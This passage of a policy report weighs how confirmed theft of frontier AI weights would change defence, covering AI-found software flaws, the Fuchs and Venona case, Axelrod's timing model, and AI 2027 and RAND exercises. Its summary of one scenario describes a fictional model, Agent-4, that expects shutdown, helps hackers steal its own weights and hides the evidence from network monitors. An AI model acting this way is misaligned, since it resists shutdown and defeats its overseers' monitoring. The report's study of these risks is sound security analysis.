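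If defenders assumed that an attacker had a model like Mythos and none did, the patches would still have removed real flaws, but volunteers would have spent much of a year on reports that mattered less than their other work. Anthropic has since shifted some of the checking to projects that opt in. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes free scans for projects that sign up, and reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand.

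### How often two searchers find the same flaw

A patch protects against a thief only if the thief would have found the flaw. Estimates of how often human searchers find a flaw that someone else already knows about are low. RAND studied a private stock of zero-day flaws in 2017 and concluded that outsiders discover about 0.87% of such a stock within 90 days, 5.7% within a year and 40% within 14 years, as CyberScoop reported. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) puts rediscovery at 12.7% overall, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android phones. These estimates come from different kinds of data and different periods, and *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) warns that the choice of period alone can change the answer a great deal.

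AI seems to have increased the overlap. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, said in April that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws within the embargo, the short period in which maintainers keep a flaw secret while they write the patch. According to VulnCheck, the AI security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. VulnCheck also noticed that between September and November the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger jumped from two to about 1,670, more than a fifth of the entries, and inferred that other people had found those flaws first. That is plausible for many of them, but Anthropic updates the ledger in batches and some entries may duplicate its own reports, so a fifth is a rough estimate of the overlap at best.

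A thief and a defender searching the same code with copies of the same model would still get different results, because a model's output is partly random. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran ten identical AI scans of Pillow, a Python library for handling images. Each scan flagged between 125 and 147 places in the code. Together they flagged 243, of which only 56 appeared in every scan. On average, three scans found 76% of the total and five found 86%, so the fourth and fifth each added about 12 new places. A defender who had run three or four scans would already have found roughly 91% of the places flagged by a thief's identical scan.

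The result is worse for other code. *Mjolnir* (2026) ran one model five times on firmware, the built-in software that starts a computer and verifies its other software. The runs found 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one run each. On average, 67% of the issues from one run also appeared in at least one of the other four, so four scans by the defender would have found about two thirds of the issues the thief found in one.

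The overlap also depends on how obvious the flaw is. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), Claude models examined small web applications five times each. Of the 158 findings that a conventional scanner also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that the scanner had not reported, 80 appeared in only one run. Some of those were false, but the rest are the sort of flaw a thief would want, because ordinary tools miss them.

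The evidence conflicts on whether another model would do as well as the stolen one. Schneier flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cheap models on 95 flaws that AISLE's system had found, and the best rediscovered 65 in four passes. One pass from each of four models found 68, because the models missed different flaws. But the researchers, who work for AISLE, told the models which files to look in, which removes much of the difficulty. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tried five models on two flaws that Mythos had found, and none found either without very revealing hints. Cloudflare's results fell in between. CyberScoop reported that older models spotted many of the same bugs but often could not work out how to exploit them. A mixture of models is therefore sensible for general defence,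 but a defender who knows exactly which model a rival holds has some reason to run that one repeatedly.

Even a defender that has already found 91% of what the thief's copy will find should expect to have missed about two flaws if the thief's scan yields 20 usable ones. If each flaw is an independent draw, the chance that the defender missed none is about 15%. The flaws it did find also stay open until someone patches them. At the 12% patch rate for open-source reports, patches would have closed about 11% of the thief's finds.

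A later model may also find what Mythos missed. In October Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux that an unreleased research model had made possible and that needed little or no action by the user. Google, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation had all been in Glasswing since April. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* explains how many flaws can remain after so much searching. Fixing one flaw is real progress if a product has six, but makes no visible difference if it has 6,000.

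### What confirmed possession would add

Suppose a government now learned that a rival held a working copy of Mythos. Glasswing would already be doing much of what it would want done, so the gain would have to come from measures that go further. They need different kinds of evidence:

| Measure | Evidence that would justify it | Cost if the evidence is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning with a copy of the stolen model | None, if defenders already have that model; possession, if they do not | Computing and reviewers' time |
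| Planning as though the model never refuses | None, though possession removes the doubt | Very little |
| Stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Signs that the copy has spread beyond the first thief | Delays for laboratories |
| Patching the rival's likely targets first | Use, with some idea of the targets | Other flaws wait longer |
| An emergency order to patch | Use of a particular flaw | Outages and lost work |

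Confirmation that a rival has stolen a model does the most to help defenders scan their code with that model when they don't already have access to it. Glasswing's partners have had Mythos for months, so proof that a rival has it too would justify more scans of the same code but no new kind of work. If the rival had taken the research model that Anthropic described in October, the partners would have nothing comparable to run. Anthropic would have to scan their software for them or give them access sooner than it planned. It also matters which version was stolen and how long ago, because a thief who retrains the model will gradually get results that differ from the original's.

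A thief who has the weights can also remove the model's refusals, so the right test of the danger is what the model can do without safeguards. That test takes little effort, and Anthropic's own doubts about safeguards are reason enough to run it even if nothing has been stolen. Confirming a theft would mainly settle the argument with anyone who still relied on safeguards.

The case for acting without proof is less straightforward in biology. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer, and those checks matter more once a model's safeguards no longer stop it from helping design something dangerous. But a state that can steal a frontier model can probably make its own DNA rather than order it from a company that might report it. Stricter screening would do most good if the weights passed from the thief to a terrorist group or onto the open internet, so the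 evidence to look for is that someone else has a copy. Rosen and Covino expect biological risks to emerge from AI in any case, so moderately stricter screening is justified even without news of a theft. Measures that delay legitimate research for weeks would need more evidence.

Proof of use could save the most time in the patch queue. VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, according to CyberScoop, about the same rate as for other flaws. If attackers exploited 1.3% of the flaws in Anthropic's 4,458 unpatched reports, that would be about 58. Maintainers patching 23 a week in random order would reach the average dangerous flaw after nearly two years. If they knew which 58 to fix, they would patch them all in under three weeks.

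No real source is that good, and the calculation treats hundreds of separate projects as one team with one queue. An informant is more likely to report that the rival is interested in, say, the software that runs power stations. If that narrowed the backlog to a tenth of its size, the same team would need about five months. Knowing only that the rival has Mythos would not narrow it.

Owners, who have to install patches once maintainers have written them, tend to act faster when a flaw is known to have been exploited. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of such flaws, and in 2021 it began setting deadlines for civilian federal agencies to fix them. The security-ratings company Bitsight reported in 2024 that organisations still took a median of 174 days, or almost six months, to fix a listed flaw, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Not all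 of that difference comes from the listing, since exploited flaws also tend to get more press and worse severity ratings, but it is the best available measure of what a warning can do when it names a flaw and comes with evidence of attacks.

Federal law allows the Department of Homeland Security to issue an emergency order to civilian agencies on reasonable suspicion, so a lack of proof would not stop it. But the order, like the warning about EternalBlue, has to name something to fix, and knowing only that a rival holds the weights does not tell agencies what that is. Rosen and Covino propose agreeing in advance which intelligence findings would trigger which responses. That would help here, provided the list distinguished between a model being stolen and a model being used to break into agencies.

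### The cost of hurrying

Administrators test patches before installing them because a bad patch can take down the system it was meant to protect. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press reported that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that such haste can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to hurried patching of this kind. Nobody has shown that it caused the other outages, and Microsoft said that AI did not cause its own. One case is too few to estimate how often hurried patching goes wrong, but the NSA's outage shows that it can happen even to a highly skilled organisation.

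Suppose, for illustration, that two weeks of testing prevents an outage for one patch in 50, and that a break-in does 20 times as much damage as an outage. Skipping the test is then worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in through that flaw during those two weeks is above 1 in 1,000. The chance is probably lower for most flaws, because attackers seem to use only about one in 75 and any single owner is one target among many. It is far higher for a flaw that a rival is actively using against that owner. A rival's possession of stolen weights raises the chance for thousands of flaws at once, by an amount nobody can estimate. An owner who responded by skipping every test would be accepting one outage for every 50 patches.

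Glasswing makes it easier to act on intelligence without losing the source. A sudden patch in 2016 might have tipped off Buckeye, but patches now arrive in much larger numbers. In May Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its own numbers to keep growing. A government could ask a software maker to fix one flaw sooner, and the patch would arrive among hundreds of others. Eoyang points out that attackers can no longer count on keeping access for long, so a rival that loses an exploit has an innocent explanation. That explanation would become less believable if the rival lost every exploit it was using while similar flaws nearby stayed open.

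## The Soviet bomb and Klaus Fuchs, 1949–1950: a faster race and a protected source

In September 1949 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. Over the following months it learned that Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who had worked on the American bomb, had given the Soviets its design. The two findings came from different sources, several months apart, so it is possible to see what the second added to the first. Project Glasswing never needed to separate two such findings.

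### Alert 112

The Soviets tested their bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August and did not announce it. Five days later, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive debris from the test in its filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert, according to Burr (2009), who edited the declassified records for the National Security Archive. Earthquakes and other natural events had caused the first 111.

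There had been so many false alarms that one more alert proved little, but checking it took only some flights and laboratory work. The Air Force sent up more planes. A private laboratory and Los Alamos, which had designed the American bomb during the war, analysed the samples. The British collected their own samples, and the US Navy tested rainwater. In a 9 September report that Foreign Policy later highlighted, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, could tell President Truman only of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific. Ten days later the Air Force concluded that the contamination came from a plutonium bomb exploded between 27 and 30 August.

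In July 1949, American analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. CIA analysts repeated that date on 20 September, three weeks after the Soviet test, because they had so little to do with the agency's scientific work.

Truman announced the test on 23 September without explaining how he knew of it. He wanted to get ahead of a Soviet announcement or a leak, according to *Truman reveals Soviet Union is now a nuclear power*, which wrongly credits seismographs with the detection. Burr thinks the announcement probably stunned Stalin. The Soviet government did not know that the Americans could detect a test, and had hoped that secrecy would give the United States no reason to speed up its own programme. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, the Soviet news agency Tass blamed the blast on large construction works and added that the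 Soviet Union had known how to make a bomb since 1947.

The announcement did very little harm to the source. It showed the Soviets that the United States had a way to detect tests, and their spies at the British Embassy later told them what it was. But the Soviets could not stop an open-air explosion from scattering debris, so the filters kept working.

### Reading the cables

The evidence against Fuchs came from codebreaking that had begun in 1943. Soviet officials in the United States sent their reports to Moscow by commercial telegraph, and the US Army kept copies. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) describes how a Soviet clerk turned the words of a message into numbers from a codebook, then added random digits from a sheet that only the recipient also had. Nobody can break such a message if each sheet is used once, but in early 1942 a Soviet printing centre produced duplicates of more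 than 35,000 sheets. When two messages used the same sheet, analysts could subtract one from the other to remove the random digits. This left the difference between the two coded texts, from which they could work out both by patient guessing.

Over almost four decades American and British analysts read parts of some 2,900 messages from the 1940s. The programme became known as Venona.

One cable reported that in June 1944 an agent codenamed REST had handed over part of a paper about separating uranium. The FBI traced the paper to the files of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, and found that K. Fuchs had written it. The cables also indicated that REST was a British scientist with a sister in the United States, and Fuchs had a sister in Massachusetts. His name also appeared in the address book of a man implicated in a Canadian spy ring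 and in a captured German document about Communists. FBI agent Robert Lamphere set out this evidence on 26 September 1949, three days after Truman's announcement, in a memorandum reprinted in the CIA's *Venona Part I Documents Illustrating US Response to Soviet Espionage*. The Armed Forces Security Agency, which by then employed the codebreakers, dated the identification to that August (AFSA (1950)).

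In the same memorandum, Lamphere suggested Arthur Weber as REST's possible courier. Weber was a chemical engineer who had worked with a known Soviet contact and for a company that dealt with Fuchs's group. The courier was actually Harry Gold, another chemist from the same circle, who confessed the following May. The FBI would have ruined an innocent man if it had treated Lamphere's suggestion as a finding, even though the same decrypts correctly led it to Fuchs.

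By 1949 Fuchs was a senior researcher at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. British investigators began questioning him late that year, and he confessed in January 1950.

### Two decisions on the hydrogen bomb

Scientists had discussed a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", since the war. It would get most of its energy from fusing light atoms and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. After the Soviet test, American officials argued about whether to build one.

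| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 September 1949 | Truman announces the Soviet test |
| 26 September | Lamphere's memorandum names Fuchs |
| 30 October | The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers report on the hydrogen bomb |
| 23 November | The Joint Chiefs of Staff call for a study of whether it would work |
| Late January 1950 | Fuchs confesses |
| 31 January | Truman orders the study |
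| 2 February | British police arrest Fuchs |
| 10 March | Truman orders preparations for production |

The documents behind the January decision are about Soviet capability. The General Advisory Committee (1949), under J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed developing the weapon. The commission then told Truman, in a report printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that it could not settle the matter itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) thought it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. They took this position two months before Fuchs confessed, and it did not depend on whether the Soviets had stolen anything.

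Truman did less on 31 January than his public announcement suggested. He asked the commission's chairman for an assessment of whether the weapon was technically feasible and left the scale and pace of the work for later, according to the archive's summary of his letter, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). That day he also ordered a review of national strategy, which became the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950). He gave the Soviet Union's probable atomic bomb and possible hydrogen bomb as the reason for the review, and his order did not mention espionage.

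*Truman announces development of H-bomb* (HISTORY.com, 2010) lists the discovery of Fuchs's spying alongside the Soviet test among the reasons for Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. The timing makes this doubtful. A CIA official noted in the agency's *Procurement from FBI of Counterespionage Information Having Positive Intelligence Value* (1950) that nobody knew in detail what Fuchs had disclosed until the British questioned him a few days before his arrest. A few senior people in Washington may have heard about Fuchs in the last days of January 1950, which would have added urgency to a case that was already complete.

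Fuchs is much more likely to have influenced the decision of 10 March. By 8 February his arrest had been reported as far away as New Zealand, in the Wanganui Chronicle's *British Atomic Scientist Is Said To Have Given Russia Highly Secret Information* (1950). He had taken part in discussions of the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos before he left in 1946. On 16 February Herbert Loper, an army general who worked on atomic weapons policy, estimated that, in the worst case, the Soviets might already be producing hydrogen bombs with such help. The Joint Chiefs and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, then asked Truman for an all-out programme.

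The State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy* lists its documents in the same order. A conversation filed under Fuchs's name in February comes between two reports to Truman from a special committee of the National Security Council. Truman's approval of the second report made the hydrogen bomb a matter of the highest urgency, and the commission began preparing to produce it before anyone knew whether it would work. According to the Nuclear Museum, in July Truman asked the chemical company DuPont to build a plant for plutonium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that the weapon needed.

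The theft therefore probably helped turn a study into preparations for production within six weeks. It is harder to say how long this would have taken without the theft. The Korean War began in June, a month before Truman wrote to DuPont, and would have been a strong reason to expand the programme even if Fuchs had never spied. I think his spying sped up the programme by months rather than years, but no document settles this.

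Loper's upper limit was far too high. The United States tested its first full hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviets did not test a comparable one until 1955. The design Fuchs had known in 1946 did not work, and American scientists did not find a workable one until 1951. Officials had learned what Fuchs gave the Soviets but overestimated what the Soviets could do with it. In a later memorandum in the State Department's records, which mentions Fuchs, an official still argued that it would be "disastrous" if the Russians developed such an arsenal first.

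Whether the faster programme was a mistake is disputed. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, written after the advisers' report was declassified, concludes that the advisers were basically right to oppose it. On that view, the news about Fuchs sped up a programme the government should not have pursued. Supporters of the programme can reply that the Soviets were already working on a hydrogen bomb, so American restraint might have let them build it first. The response to the false alarm about Soviet production was not a total waste, because the new plant's plutonium could also be used in ordinary atomic bombs.

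Burr attaches more weight to the first discovery. He calls the effect of losing the atomic monopoly decisive and counts it among the reasons for *NSC 68*, which called for a huge increase in military spending. The Soviets had hidden their test to avoid this reaction. Designers of simulated AI races often assume that governments would react similarly to a rival's gains. But the test would have had much the same effect if Soviet scientists had designed the bomb without help.

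### An estimate that left out espionage

The theft bore more directly on how soon the Soviets would have a bomb. A week after Fuchs's arrest, the committee responsible for American estimates of Soviet atomic progress complained that nobody had told it about him. Its July 1949 estimate had made "no allowance" for successful espionage on the bomb's design. The committee wrote that it would have given an "appreciably" earlier date if it had known in June what the case implied.

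How much earlier is open to question. Burr reports that intelligence on the American programme saved the Soviets a year or two. Subtracting that from mid-1953 gives a date between mid-1951 and mid-1952, still about two to three years after the actual test. The analysts had also failed to consider other evidence, such as details CIA officers had acquired about the production in East Germany of a metal used in refining uranium.

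The committee also had reason to suspect theft without knowing about Fuchs. Igor Gouzenko, a code clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945 and revealed that Soviet agents had penetrated the American bomb project. The Canadian government published an account of his revelations in 1946. An analyst could have spent a few days producing a second estimate, with an earlier date, that assumed the design had leaked. This is a good use of the assume-theft policy because only an estimate was at stake. The analysts instead assumed that the design had not leaked, and apparently did not test that assumption.

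In October 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson asked Hillenkoetter, the CIA director, why the Soviets should "stumble on" the best method of making a bomb without some help. Hillenkoetter answered that Soviet science was highly proficient. Lamphere, at the FBI, had written his memorandum on Fuchs three weeks before. The CIA's atomic analysts had asked the FBI for information on 21 September but received little of value, and they did not learn of the case until Fuchs was under arrest.

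CIA officials disagreed about whether the FBI was to blame. One drafted a letter to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, arguing that knowledge of a major theft could "completely change" the estimates. The official who forwarded the draft pointed out that Fuchs was a British case and the FBI had not been free to discuss it. Both had a point. Fuchs had not yet confessed in September, but the FBI could have told the estimators then that a Los Alamos physicist was probably a Soviet agent. They would have known that the Soviets might have the plutonium bomb's design, and perhaps early ideas about the hydrogen bomb.

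Some actions did require proof of the theft. The British could remove Fuchs from Harwell only because they knew his name. His information led the FBI to Gold, and Gold's information helped it find David Greenglass, a soldier who had spied at Los Alamos. Greenglass then implicated his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Investigators could not have identified any of them just by assuming that secrets leak. The arrests came too late to recover the design, but they shut down this route for leaks. A defender whose AI weights had been stolen would likewise want to find whoever took them before the next model was stolen too.

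### The price of keeping Venona secret

Fuchs and Gold confessed, so prosecutors did not need the decrypted cables. Prosecution was harder when a suspect stayed silent. In March 1949 the FBI arrested Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst and the first person it caught through Venona. Hoover, or someone above him, forbade the FBI's witnesses to mention the decrypts. Lamphere testified instead that a reliable "confidential informant" had cast suspicion on her. Appeals courts overturned both of her convictions over wiretapping and her arrest without a warrant, so the decrypts might not have saved the case.

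Theodore Hall was a Harvard physics student who went to Los Alamos at 18. Around 1950 the codebreakers translated a 1944 message describing his recruitment by Soviet intelligence. FBI agents questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing and the government never charged him. Benson and Warner think he probably wasn't charged because prosecutors could not have made a case without revealing Venona. Even with the cables, prosecutors might have lost, since a defence lawyer would have challenged partly deciphered messages that referred to someone by a codename.

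In *Venona*, Haynes and Klehr (2017) count 349 US citizens and residents, including Hall, whom the cables identify as having had covert ties to Soviet intelligence. Few of them were charged with espionage, partly because of secrecy, but also because American courts refused wiretap evidence and the FBI seldom caught anyone passing documents.

By this time Moscow knew much about the codebreaking programme. William Weisband, a Russian-speaking adviser who had joined the codebreakers' section in 1945, was a Soviet agent. Spartacus Educational's *Venona Project* quotes a Soviet report that his material led to countermeasures that made American codebreaking less effective. In autumn 1949 Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who also spied for Moscow, arrived in Washington and began receiving the programme's translations. According to a Soviet file that Benson and Warner cite, he had learned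 by late September that Fuchs was under suspicion. The CIA's atomic analysts did not learn this until about four months later. In October Moscow began warning Fuchs's American contacts that they might have to flee, and some of them escaped.

The codebreakers' agency suspended Weisband in May 1950. He later served a year in prison for failing to appear before a grand jury, but nobody charged him with espionage. The government kept Venona secret for another 45 years. Benson explains that work on it continued until 1980 because the FBI, the CIA and allied services still hoped to identify the remaining codenames.

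The secret still had some value after Philby lost his Washington post in 1951. The Soviets could no longer see which new messages the Americans were reading, and an unidentified spy might have felt safer than he should. Benson and Warner find the continued secrecy "not illogical" with the Korean War under way and a larger war possible. But the Soviets could do nothing about the messages themselves, because they had sent almost all of the readable ones by 1948 and the Americans had copies.

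The secrecy also did other harm in the United States. Some people suspected that known spies were still at large, while others suspected that the government was persecuting innocent people. Even intelligence officers without access to Venona came to dismiss the spy cases of the 1940s as hysteria, and some probably underestimated Soviet espionage as a result. Truman may never have heard of Venona. He kept calling the charges against Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, a "red herring", although the FBI had concluded by June 1950 that Hiss appeared in the cables.

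### Axelrod's model

The people who ran Venona never had a rule for deciding when a case was important enough to justify exposing the program. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod worked one out for secret resources in general, including broken codes, spies and double agents. He starts by observing that using such a resource usually risks revealing it, so its owner may do better to save it for a more important occasion.

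He illustrates the choice with a dice game. His published results fit a charge of $3.50 for each roll and a payment of $3 per point on the roll the player accepts. A player who always accepts the first roll makes $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher raises the average to $8.25, but holding out for a six loses $3 on average because the player pays for so many rolls.

A secret source is harder to manage than the dice, since it can disappear while its owner waits. The rival may change its codes or catch the informant for unrelated reasons. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extend the model to hacking tools and give this formula for the value of a source, V:

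V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

The owner sets a threshold and uses the source whenever the stakes reach it. The chance of that in a given year is p, and G is the average stake when it happens. S is the probability that the source survives being used, and P the probability that it survives a year without being used. The factor w, here 0.9, reduces the value of next year's results compared with this year's. Solving for V gives:

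V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

Suppose the roll of a fair die sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. The source has an 80% chance of lasting the year if its owner doesn't use it and a 40% chance if the owner does.

| Use the source when the stakes are at least | Chance in a given year | Average stakes when used | Value of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.0 | 5.75 |
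| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 17% | 6.0 | 2.94 |

The best policy is to wait until the stakes are 3 before using the source. Each use lowers the source's chance of survival by 40 percentage points, which reduces the expected value of future years by 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1. Using the source is therefore worthwhile at stakes of 3 but not at 2. This is one way to calculate a figure like the 8 units that the government in the report's opening example lost whenever it exposed its source.

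If the source has only a 10% chance of lasting the year even when left alone, the owner should use it at once, whatever the stakes. The owner should also use it at once if doing so doesn't affect its chance of surviving, because saving it then gains nothing.

By the early 1950s Venona had come close to that last case. The messages were safe in American files, and two spies, Weisband and Philby, had told Moscow about the codebreaking. Using decrypts against someone like Hall would have revealed little that the Soviets did not know, so by Axelrod's reasoning the threshold for using them should have been low. But the officials who kept the secret could not be sure how much the two spies had passed on, and they may have worried about other codes they hoped to break in similar ways.

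An owner who does not know that a source has been betrayed will also wait too long to use it. An owner who believes the source has an 80% chance of lasting the year will wait for stakes of 3. If the real chance is 10%, and using the source halves that, this policy is worth 3.19, compared with 3.66 for using the source immediately, a loss of 13%. Axelrod warns that leaders may become overconfident in predicting their opponents just when the stakes are highest.

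The model also assumes that next year's stakes are likely to be as high as this year's. With stolen AI weights, the stakes would probably fall as the weights age. An agency with an informant inside the rival's laboratory would therefore have less reason to wait than the officials protecting Venona had. It would have even less reason if it instead held copies of the laboratory's records, because the rival could not take those back.

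## Simulated thefts and crises: AI 2027 and RAND's exercises

The news about Fuchs probably hurried the United States into preparing to produce a hydrogen bomb. An AI developer that learned of a theft would face a similar decision about how fast to move. It could speed up to stay ahead of the thief, keep to its plans, or press its government to negotiate limits for both sides. No developer is known to have faced this choice, so the evidence comes from a fictional scenario, crisis exercises and mathematical models of races.

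### A theft in February 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month story about the arrival of AI that outperforms people. The group wrote it as a forecast and backed it with estimates. In it, an invented American company, OpenBrain, is about six months ahead of an invented Chinese one, DeepCent, in mid-2026. OpenBrain uses its models mainly to speed up its own research, so anyone who steals one can speed up their research too.

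In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence believes it can steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders must choose between taking the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one. This is Axelrod's timing problem from the thief's side. They wait, and in February 2027 they take Agent-2, which can triple the speed of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. The prospect of detection delays the theft by some months, but as a result OpenBrain loses a more valuable model.

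The thieves use an insider's access to copy the file in pieces in under two hours. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic flags an unusual transfer, and the company's leaders tell the White House. Real detection may be slower. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, reports a poll of ten participants at a security workshop, who on average gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would learn of such a theft within a month. Dean adjusted the figure upwards and assumed that the government would find out in time. A story needs a single outcome, but a planner should keep the poll's figure in mind, because a month is a long time when the lead is only six months.

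The US government first adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The company later closes many of its data centres' fast outside connections, so that copying its next model would take more than three months. The group expects this to slow research only a little. If so, OpenBrain should have done it before the theft, without waiting for proof. But Dean expects the highest level of security to take about 12 months even with the government's help, and a company might reasonably want evidence before accepting that much disruption.

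The president also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which would make no sense without evidence of who took the file. The attacks do no serious immediate damage because China, expecting sabotage, has moved 40% of its AI computing power to one heavily guarded site and cut it off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan. The retaliation gains almost nothing and makes war more likely, and it would have carried the same risk if the alarm had been false.

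Dean's forecasts help explain the failure. They use a measure called the hacking horizon, which is how long a top team of five people would need for a task that a model completes half the time.

| | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's hacking horizon | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| DeepCent's hacking horizon | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
| OpenBrain's advantage | 2.4 times | 4 times | 50 times |
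| Slowdown of DeepCent's research through sabotage | 3% | 10% | 40% |

The workshop participants thought the United States would need about a 23-fold advantage to gain one month of lead in three months of sabotage. Two months after the theft, its advantage is a tenth of that. The thief can also use the stolen model to find and fix weaknesses in its own network, which makes retaliation harder. The December figure looks more promising for deterring rivals by threatening sabotage, but it depends on OpenBrain's models improving at a pace nobody has yet seen.

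A shortage of chips slows DeepCent more than the cyberattacks do. In August 2027 it has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, works at about half its pace, and remains two months behind. In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and asks to shelve it until they know more. Managers hesitate because DeepCent is so close, and would presumably hesitate just as much if DeepCent had come that close without theft.

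### A theft that nobody notices

The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two American competitors, each only a month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead by early 2026. It also stresses that when the first scenario came out, the group considered 2027 the most likely single year for superhuman AI, but its median forecast was later. Dean has acknowledged a smaller inconsistency about when DeepCent improves its security, but left the figures unchanged.

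The new scenario has two thefts, the first of which resembles the original. In the second, in October 2027, Agent-4 is helping to run OpenBrain's cybersecurity and expects the company to shut it down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers copy its weights and hides the evidence, so a monitor on the owner's network would not reveal the theft. The White House, unaware that DeepCent has a copy, then has Agent-4 shut down because it judges the model probably misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend.

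In November, American intelligence notices that DeepCent's AI has improved enormously in less than two months, but does not know why. The president uses emergency powers to transfer most of OpenBrain's computing power to a competitor whose model looks more trustworthy. Proof of theft would have added little to the case for the transfer, since DeepCent's progress was reason enough.

With proof of the copy, Washington could also have given Beijing its full evidence that Agent-4 was dangerous. In the story, it publishes a redacted report, which fails to convince Chinese experts, partly because their own AI misleads them. A private warning might have failed too, but it would have had little downside, and the owner of a stolen model has test results and records of its behaviour that the thief may lack.

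### The day after AGI

RAND runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, though participants in the exercises disagreed about the definition. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots. Girven, also of RAND, lists Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency among the other scenarios.

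In Two Moonshots, participants advise the American president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Intelligence agencies first tell them that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that its model has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks for government support. The exercise is about a rival's plans and capability and includes no theft, so it bears on stolen weights only indirectly.

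Participants had trouble judging whether the technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess frontier AI at home and abroad. A confirmed theft would give them better information than most intelligence about a foreign programme, because the defender has the same model and can test it to learn the minimum that the rival can do.

Participants disagreed mainly about what the rival could gain by reaching AGI first, and a theft would not settle that. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's. Those who emphasised safety would have given up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Six runs are too few to show how often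 real officials would take each side, but they do show that people can respond to the same report in opposite ways.

Other exercises suggest that the response might also be badly informed or late. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that governments in RAND's European exercises depended on what the developer chose to tell them, and that international negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis. In Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies, governments that think they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the leader, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A leader that responds to theft by racing ahead could provoke such an attack.

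### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

The players in these games see their rivals' progress and react to it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to examine whether such knowledge makes everyone safer. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone equally.

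A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice follows a short formula:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (with a maximum of 1)

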